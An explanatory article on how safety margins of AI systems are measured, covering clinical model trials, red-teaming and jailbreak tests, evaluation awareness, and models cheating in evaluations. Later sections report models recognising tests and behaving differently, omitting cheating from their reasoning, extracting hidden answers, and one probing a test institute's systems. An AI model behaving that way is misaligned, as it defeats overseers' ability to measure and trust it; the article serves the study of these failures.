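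The police say that no misread led to a stop or an arrest. Under their rules, a dispatcher compares the photograph with the listed plate, and an officer must confirm the plate by eye before stopping the car. If the 1,011 misreads were independent, the upper confidence bound on the rate of misreads leading to a stop or an arrest would be about 0.3 per cent. But the cameras flagged one man's car at least six times after mistaking a 9 for an 8, so the misreads weren't fully independent and the true bound is somewhat higher. The harm that matters most is stopping an innocent driver, and the relevant failure rate for that is the rate for the cameras and the police together.

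### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system receives live data and the testers log its output, but staff work as they did before. This reveals problems that may not appear in old records, such as a laboratory result that reaches the system an hour late. It also shows how many alerts staff would have to deal with.

Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own patients' records. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested it at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the northeastern United States. They first trained it on about 250,000 of the group's past encounters (hospital stays and emergency visits). From March to August 2024, the model scored patients every 15 minutes, but clinicians did not see the scores. The final sample contained 198,494 encounters at nine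 hospitals.

This time, the results were in line with the vendor's figures. Under Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89, compared with the 0.84 to 0.88 Epic had reported on the same definition. At a sensitivity of 60 per cent, the positive predictive value was 20 per cent, within Epic's range of 14 to 20 per cent.

The result still depended on the definition of sepsis. The AUC rose to 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting and fell to 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. The quality-reporting definition gave the highest AUC but not the highest positive predictive value. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, 6.8 per cent of alerts were correct under that definition, compared with 11.4 per cent under Sepsis-3. One reason is that fewer encounters met the quality-reporting definition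 (1.2 per cent) than met Sepsis-3 (2.9 per cent).

With the best-balanced threshold for Sepsis-3, the model caught 82 per cent of cases, typically 3.4 hours before the patient met the criteria. But it flagged 21 per cent of all encounters, an average of about 250 a day across the nine hospitals over the five and a half months. Staff would have had to evaluate nearly nine flagged encounters to find one case of sepsis. The trial let the hospitals reject that threshold, or limit the alerts to certain wards, without having disturbed anyone.

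Dutta and colleagues also checked whether the model's predictions merely reflected doctors' suspicions. Its AUC didn't fall when they used only predictions made before doctors ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only predictions made before the first lactic acid test, which is an early sign that staff are worried about sepsis. The revised model is much better than the original on this point, but some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis may still come from the staff's own suspicions.

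A second evaluation shows why it helps to keep the output hidden. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied 227,091 encounters at four US health systems after the revised model had gone live and staff could see its alerts. An alert might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and because Sepsis-3 uses those orders to help identify cases, the model could appear more accurate than it was. The researchers found no change in the rate of sepsis after the launch, which suggests that the effect was small. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

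Each health system had trained the model on its own records. Their results differed considerably, even when the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60 per cent of cases:

| Health system | AUC | Encounters with sepsis | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
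| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Epic had reported AUCs between 0.83 and 0.86 from its own validation at three sites. Michigan's AUC was just below that range and two of the others were above it, so the claim was reasonable as an overall summary. But a hospital couldn't have used it to choose a threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. The table also shows the effect of base rates. MetroHealth had the best specificity, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

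The 60 per cent figure excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. The researchers left them out because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that period. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the model's sensitivity there from 60 to about 42 per cent.

The revised model outperformed the original on every measure at all four health systems, where the original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the original. A favourable evaluation of the revised model is no evidence that the original works well at those organisations, or that the revised model works well where it hasn't been trained on local records.

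A silent trial can't show whether patients benefit, since nobody acts on the output. Dutta and colleagues knew of only one study that linked an Epic sepsis model to a possible improvement in outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44 per cent lower after one hospital system introduced alerts. But staff looking harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which are less likely to be fatal, so the death rate can fall even if the alerts save no one.

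Silent trials are also less informative about chatbots. If the pharmacy chain hides the chatbot's answer, the customer can't respond to it, so the trial tests only the first message of each conversation. The chain should also plan beforehand to intervene if the hidden chatbot flags a dangerous dose that a pharmacist has missed. Intervening would protect the customer, even though that case would no longer show what would have happened without the chatbot.

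### Randomised trials with users

To find out whether a system helps people, a deployer has to compare people who use it with a similar group who don't. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, including in ways nobody has measured.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run at Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Participants then chose a course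 of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group did just as well at choosing a course of action and significantly better at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one.

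The models alone failed to name a relevant condition in about 5 per cent of cases, while people using them failed in more than 65 per cent. For a health service that tolerated a failure rate of 20 per cent, the safety factor would be about 4 based on the first figure but about 0.3 based on the second.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only some of the necessary details. The models suggested about two possible conditions per conversation, most of them wrong, and users were poor at picking the right one. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the models correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in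 a dark room.

Benchmark scores didn't predict these failures. Bean, Payne and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got that scenario right.

They also replaced the participants with an AI model that played the patient in 300 simulated conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than real people did. Their choices were also much more uniform, and in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one. Their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to that of real people. A vendor that tests its chatbot only on simulated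 users may therefore overestimate the chatbot's safety margin without learning which cases are dangerous.

The trial's participants were acting out a scenario, so they may have tried less hard than someone with a real headache, or thought more clearly. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and AI companies have since released much more capable models. Better medical knowledge alone wouldn't have helped much, because the models already named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases when given the full scenario. A newer model might do better by asking about missing symptoms and giving clearer advice. The researchers are unsure whether gains on benchmarks will carry over to real users, and only another trial could settle that.

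The size of the groups also limits what the trial can rule out. With 600 responses in each group, a comparison between two groups has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 8 percentage points in how often people choose the right course of action. It could miss a smaller benefit or harm from the models.

Detecting a change in the rate of a rare failure takes far more people. To find out whether its chatbot raised the rate of wrong doses from 1 in 1,000 customers to 1 in 500, the pharmacy chain would need about 23,500 customers in each group, and it would expose half of them to the risk it was trying to measure. The chain would do better to measure the chatbot's wrong doses on past questions, then run a trial of a few hundred people with invented prescriptions to find out how often customers misunderstand a correct answer or notice a wrong one.

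## Testing safeguards against deliberate misuse

The volunteers in the Oxford trial left out symptoms and misread answers, but none of them was trying to make the chatbot do harm. Some of the pharmacy chain's customers might try to, and one who wants it to name a fatal dose may keep asking after the first refusal.

When misuse is deliberate, a safeguard's failure rate depends on the attacker as well as the chatbot. A novice with ten minutes and a specialist with a week will get different results from the same safeguard. A tester therefore has to report how much time, skill and access the attackers had, and how many times they tried.

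### What a fixed set of attempts measures

The cheapest way to test safeguards is to send a model harmful requests written in advance. Scale AI's *Fortress*, for example, contains more than 1,000 prompts that experts designed to get past safeguards, on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and fraud. Each prompt has a harmless counterpart, which exposes models that score well by refusing everything. Scale AI has published 500 of the prompts and keeps others private, because a developer could train a model to refuse the published ones.

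Testing every model on the same prompts makes the results easy to compare. But unlike an attacker's prompts, these don't change in response to the model's answers, so a model that refuses all of them may still fail on a new one.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used set prompts to test whether ten chatbots would help users who seemed to be planning violence. ASIS International reports that eight of them helped in more than half of their responses. Claude was one of the two that refused more than half the time, and it discouraged the user in 76 per cent of responses. But US government investigators, who could keep trying, obtained information for planning an attack from four chatbots, including Claude.

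The choice of attacks can decide the result of a test. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, notes that recent papers reported success rates of 42 to 98 per cent for prompt injection against agents that operate a computer. Saban rebuilt the techniques as hand-written templates and ran them against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in a web browser. None of the 140 multi-step attacks succeeded, which puts an upper bound of 2.6 per cent on the success rate if the attacks were independent.

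Saban attributes most of the gap to the wording of the attacks. The earlier researchers had optimised theirs by automated trial and error, and nobody can reproduce their figures without the resulting text. Many of the high figures also came from retired models, or from the most vulnerable model in a paper's sample. The 2.6 per cent bound therefore applies to hand-written templates, and an attacker who can optimise the text may do much better. Saban also cautions against extending the result beyond web browsing, which developers have worked especially hard to protect.

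Researchers can't easily check whether a test set resembles real attacks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two widely used sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. This difference is expected because most users aren't attackers, so it doesn't show that the benchmarks misrepresent attacks. Checking that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

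### The US government's covert tests

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. It released the results on 18 November as report GAO-27-108814. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO chose the four platforms using survey and web traffic data. It randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. It tested each platform once. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

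All four platforms put up some resistance, but the investigators got usable information from each in under 12 hours. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company defended its record by telling GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, a third had led to benign answers, a third to refusals and a third to something less harmful than the investigators wanted. Those proportions didn't prevent the outcome, because an attacker needs only the few answers that get through.

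Experts consulted by GAO confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the plans also used inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and proposed a date on which no event was taking place. GAO called the plans "largely viable", but it was judging whether the information could help somebody plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed. Its investigators had added outside sources and their own experience when they assembled the plans.

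GAO also acknowledged that the tests captured one point in time, were too few for statistical significance, and don't support comparisons between platforms. After one success in one test, the success rate for repeats of that test could be anywhere from 5 to 100 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Pooling the four tests would raise the lower limit to 47 per cent (0.05^(1/4)), but this assumes that every platform was equally vulnerable, which nothing in the design justifies.

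Anthropic objected that GAO had not measured what the same investigators could have found without a chatbot, so the tests did not show any uplift from using one. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope. This is a good objection to the claim that chatbots make attacks easier, but it doesn't affect the narrower finding that the safeguards failed. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic accepts that persistent testers can extract harmful answers by lying about why they want them. Anthropic also said it couldn't verify GAO's findings and, in a letter quoted by Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, asked for enough detail to reproduce them. GAO has withheld the prompts from the public because they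 might help real attackers, so other researchers can't repeat the tests.

SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, pointed out that it moderates different kinds of account differently and that GAO had used paid US accounts, which the company considers lower-risk than free or foreign ones. The result for Grok may therefore not hold for free accounts, which is a reason to record the type of access in any such test. This is only limited reassurance, though, because an attacker may also be able to pay for an account.

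OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added. It also reran the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. Astra refused the prompts behind three responses that OpenAI judged to have fallen short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, fewer than 1 per cent of the responses fell short by OpenAI's count. GAO still obtained information that it considered usable in an attack.

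Nobody outside OpenAI has verified the replay. Even if it is accurate, it only repeated a fixed set of requests. GAO's investigators had chosen those requests in response to the older model's answers, and would have tried something else when Astra refused. The replay is evidence that OpenAI has blocked the approaches GAO used. GAO would have to start again with Astra to find out whether it would hold up for 12 hours.

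### What a success proves and what a clean test proves

Some jailbreaks reported in testing may not be real. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming program that reported a large number of jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that the scorer counted as successes because they quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that scorers of this type flag roughly 90 per cent of real successes and 30 per cent of harmless responses. If 5 per cent of attempts really succeed, only about 14 per cent of the flagged responses are real successes (0.045 / 0.33).

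A verified successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, no matter how many other attacks on the same system are unsuccessful. A test that finds no successful attack shows only that this amount and kind of effort didn't produce one. Kaur agrees that the two results bear on different questions, but argues that a test that finds none can still be strong evidence about how often a system fails, depending on how rare the failure is.

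Kaur compares two possible failure rates, p and half of p. If n independent prompts produce no failures, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by:

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

AdvBench has 520 prompts. When p is 1 in 100, a clean result on all of them multiplies the odds of the higher rate against the lower one by about 0.07. When p is 1 in 1,000, the multiplier is 0.77, which would hardly change anyone's mind. A regulator who starts with even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay would want a multiplier of 0.01, which takes 915 clean prompts when p is 1 in 100 and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000.

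A single failure can be mildly reassuring about the failure rate, p. If p is 1 in 100, about five failures should be expected in 520 prompts, so finding only one makes the higher rate about seven times less likely. This offers little reassurance about a harm such as mass-casualty weapons, where the concern is whether an attacker can get the answer at all.

When attackers adapt, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, so an expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, has run only one. A second trial requires a different person to start again with no information from the first. By this definition, GAO's 300 prompts to one platform were a single trial.

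An expert's campaign can be much more informative than a single prompt. Suppose an expert would break 90 per cent of unsafe systems but only 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the expert fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of 9 (0.9 / 0.1). Achieving the same reduction with individual prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the expert would also break 85 per cent of acceptable systems, a failed campaign lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5 (0.15 / 0.1). These rates are Kaur's illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real team.

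By the same reasoning, GAO's successes tell us little about how chatbots differ. GAO had already stated in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse. If a method breaks nearly every system, breaking one more is almost no evidence of whether that system is better or worse than the rest.

When testers find no failures in a system, they need a positive control to interpret the result. This is a system known to be vulnerable, on which the same people try the same methods. If they fail there too, their failure to break the new system is not evidence that it is safe. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. It is even harder to estimate how often a method breaks an acceptable system, because someone must first establish that the system is acceptable.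 In nine public safety disclosures, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both the exact number of failures and the exact number of trials.

### The UK institute's tests, measured in hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) records how long its experts need to break a safeguard. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI writes that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. However, the time needed to find them has grown. For biological misuse, it rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

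In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk at FAR.AI, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, says the underlying time rose from about 10 minutes to 7 hours. But the protection covers only some subjects. In one comparison, biological misuse took 5 hours and other harmful content took 10 minutes. A single figure for a model's resistance would hide that difference, and a deployer mainly worried about something other than weapons should plan for the shorter time.

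Getting past the safeguards on different companies' latest models took anywhere from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. General ability explains only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to misuse (R² = 0.097). AISI, quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, says the differences usually come from how much the developer has invested in defences. A buyer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to misuse.

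More recent results are in the same range. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Indian Express' reprint of a May 2026 New York Times article) reports that the red team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. This doesn't show that safeguards have stopped improving, because the test covered hacking rather than biology and the team's methods improve too.

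How easily a safeguard can be broken also depends on the attacker's access to the model. Davies estimates that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. In a post of 26 October 2026, AISI assessed one safeguard intended for open-weight models, leaving dangerous material out of the training data. It found that this was effective for open-weight protein models but might not last if someone trained the model further. The time it takes to break a safeguard through a chat window is no guide to how long it would last against someone who has the weights.

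### FAR.AI's tests, measured in dollars

FAR.AI measures effort in money. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), describes a toolkit that combines more than 60 publicly documented techniques. The team ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of five subject areas.

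| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | From expert-guided search | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The first two rows show how much the attacker's skill matters. About 2 per cent of the random attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked, compared with 46 per cent of those guided by an expert. A vendor could truthfully report either figure as the model's attack success rate.

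They also provide the positive control that Kaur asks for. Because the same search found hundreds of jailbreaks in Grok and Gemini, its failure on the other two models is good evidence that those two are much more robust against these attacks. But the $14,200 is the cost of a search that used public techniques and found nothing, and a team with better ideas might succeed for less. FAR.AI itself calls its standard a floor and says that meeting it doesn't make a model secure.

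### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

In late 2026, Gray Swan began publishing comparisons of how models behave as agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often hidden instructions take control of a model within 15 attacks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* adds that the attacks all differ. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 2.3 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5 per cent, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3 per cent.

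These figures are more useful than a rate per attempt because they state the number of attacks, and repeated attempts can quickly use up a safety margin. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025) reported, citing the International AI Safety Report, that attackers given ten attempts succeeded about half the time. That figure and Gemini's 2.3 per cent come from different tests, so the difference between them can't be read as a year's progress.

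The ranking supports the claim that Gemini 4 Argon resisted these attacks far better than Nemotron, but it can't separate the two Gemini models. Telling 2.3 from 2.5 per cent would take about 92,000 independent trials on each model, by the sample-size formula for comparing two refusal rates. The ranking also doesn't rank the models for safety in general. On reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest, at 0.8 per cent. That test has only 25 scenarios, so a rate of 0.8 per cent must come from running each one several times, and the effective sample may be small.

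Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the conclusions. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models appear in the ranking. Nvidia ranked last on prompt injection, which is some evidence that the partnership didn't soften that result, but outsiders would need the attacks and scoring rules to check it.

Deployers should expect their own agents to have a different rate from the one in the tracker. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, argues that companies hosting an open-weight model themselves want to know how it behaves by default, and the tracker suits that purpose. It doesn't measure the effect of a deployer's own tools and filters, or of more than 15 attempts by an attacker. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

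### Whether attacker effort can serve as a safety margin

Hours and dollars seem a natural replacement for load in the engineer's safety factor, which would then be the effort needed to break the safeguard divided by the effort an attacker is likely to make. If the pharmacy chain expected attackers to spend up to $1,000, the factor based on FAR.AI's figures would be about 0.06 for Grok 4.5, 0.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than 14 for Claude Fable 5.

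If experts can eventually break every system, a pass-or-fail test gives every system the same grade. Measuring the effort required avoids this problem. AISI's times, for example, distinguish a system that lasts 10 minutes from one that lasts 7 hours. The added hours are valuable if most attackers give up, or if the company notices them first. GAO's tests cast doubt on whether companies will notice in time. According to IBTimes UK, one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended.

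The measurements need to be repeated. Suppose a team is equally likely to succeed in every hour of searching a given model. If it searches each of two models once and takes 40 times as long to succeed on the second, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to 1,600. Ten separate searches on each model, with the same ratio between the average times, would narrow the interval to between about 16 and 99.

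On the same assumption, if a team searches for T hours without success, the chance of success per hour is at most about 3/T, by the rule of three. To show that an equally skilled attacker with 10 hours has less than a 5 per cent chance of success, the team needs about 580 hours without a success. METR's demand for thousands of hours of failed red-teaming therefore makes sense, since 3,000 hours would lower the bound for the same attacker to about 1 per cent.

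Kaur's definition of a trial complicates this calculation, because hours within one campaign aren't independent. A team that has run out of ideas learns little from its last thousand hours. Splitting the time between several teams that don't share their findings gives better evidence, but the bound still covers only attackers whose skill, tools and access are similar to the testers'.

A more serious problem is that the effort needed to break a safeguard doesn't stay constant. Each cable takes a full overload to break, but the first person to find a universal jailbreak can publish it, and others can then use it within minutes. Attackers can also switch to the weakest product that will answer their question, as FAR.AI points out. Safeguards that take 7 hours to break therefore protect the developer's own service but may not prevent the harm.

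The effort needed to defeat a safeguard is therefore a sound way to compare it with another, provided the same people test both with the same tools. It stops being valid as an absolute margin when somebody finds an easier method. The pharmacy chain could commission three teams to try their methods on an older chatbot that it knows is vulnerable, then work separately on the current one for a fixed number of hours. It would record the time to each verified failure, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model or a new attack becomes public.

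## Comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour after release

The pharmacy chain's tests, including those with real questions and hired attackers, forecast how its chatbot will behave once customers use it. The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between an AI system's results in pre-release tests and its behaviour in use.

Unrealistic test questions cause part of the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and its behaviour after release. The model can also contribute to the gap by behaving differently when it recognises a test, or by exploiting a loophole to pass. Finding the size of the gap requires measuring the same behaviour before and after release.

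### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured it at OpenAI in three ways, using the model GPT-5.2:

- **Detection:** a separate copy of the model reads a whole transcript and classifies it as real use or a test.
- **Stated awareness:** a monitoring model searches the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) for statements that somebody is testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intended.
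- **Metagaming:** a monitoring model searches the chain of thought for any reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or watched.

| Measure | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts classified as tests | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Stated awareness | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of its false alarms in real conversations came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

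Detection shows only that a model can identify a test when asked. The other two measures show how often, without prompting, it considers whether it is being tested. That is closer to what a tester needs to know, but these measures miss anything the model leaves out of its written reasoning.

The problem persists in newer models. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's system card describes more stated metagaming than GPT-5.5 showed. These rates can't be compared with the figures for GPT-5.2 because they depend heavily on the tests used. Rates for a single model ranged from 0.84 to 76 per cent.

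A model's awareness that it is being tested matters for a safety margin only if it changes what the model does. OpenAI has written that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero on Anthropic's existing tests, but rose to about 8 per cent when researchers suppressed a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising tests. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that awareness affected the results, although suppressing the pattern may have disturbed other behaviour too.

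A small difference in behaviour between testing and use can eliminate a large safety margin. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the tasks it classifies as real and 0.1 per cent of those it classifies as tests. It classifies 99 per cent of tests correctly but misclassifies 5 per cent of real tasks as tests. Its failure rate is about 0.11 per cent in testing (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1) and 0.96 per cent in use (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 1). If the tolerable rate is 0.5 per cent, the safety factor is about 4.6 based on testing but about 0.5 in use.

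A tester can't make this correction for a real model without knowing both failure rates, and the model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to estimate them. OpenAI reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A future model that never mentions being tested might be unaware of the test, or might have stopped writing such thoughts down.

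### Cheating in evaluations

A model can also distort a test by cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid. Calling an action cheating doesn't imply that the model intended to deceive anyone.

The institute used its hacking tests, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated environment. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. A monitoring model read the record of each run and marked any attempt. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for five models:

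| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs. If the other models had about as many runs, chance could easily explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and thinks how a developer trains a model substantially affects cheating.

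The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target and probed the test software for answers. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

Asking the models about their cheating afterwards was unreliable, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning helped only sometimes. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87 per cent of its cheating actions, because the model determines when it produces written reasoning.

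AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts to cheat. It also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results. A buyer should ask whether a vendor also reviews transcripts by hand, since an automatic scorer will normally count a stolen answer as correct.

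### How one scoring rule moved a result from 11 to 270 hours

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the treatment of cheating can matter. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. The test contains more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

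METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways. The last column below adds a safety factor for a hypothetical developer that considers a 40-hour time horizon dangerous.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Safety factor |
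|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 3.5 |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 0.6 |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Below 0.15 |

The developer would have a comfortable margin under the usual rule and none under the other two. Counting cheating as failure may understate capability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without one. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

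METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. That judgment may well be right, but the test itself no longer supports a margin. Developers who rely on capability thresholds should therefore settle on the scoring rule before the test and also publish the result under alternative rules.

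METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected the misbehaviour and shared incidents with it. METR would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because such a model might have learned to avoid detection.

### Tests built from real usage

One way to make a test harder to recognise is to build it from conversations that people have already had. OpenAI's researchers described such tests in December 2025 and published a much larger study in 2026. Williams and colleagues call the method deployment simulation:

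1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Keep each one up to a message from the user and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet listed.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind and count how often it occurs. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

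To protect privacy, the researchers used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software first removed account identifiers and identifiable information, and the researchers published only aggregate results. They excluded business accounts, the API, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not apply to those.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. On the evaluation-awareness measures, the simulated conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real ones. The detector classified 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ones.

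OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of challenging prompts, taken from real messages that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21 per cent of the harassment prompts in that set. In deployment, harassment occurred in 63.4 of every 100,000 replies, a rate about 330 times lower. The 21 per cent should not be read as a deployment rate, as OpenAI warns in its card for Astra.

The challenging prompts can also miss an increase in unsafe answers. Neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-5.4 gave any unsafe answers to the prompts about extremism, but the rate in deployment rose more than fivefold between the two models, from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. Deployment simulation predicted a rise, though a much smaller one.

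### How accurate the forecasts were
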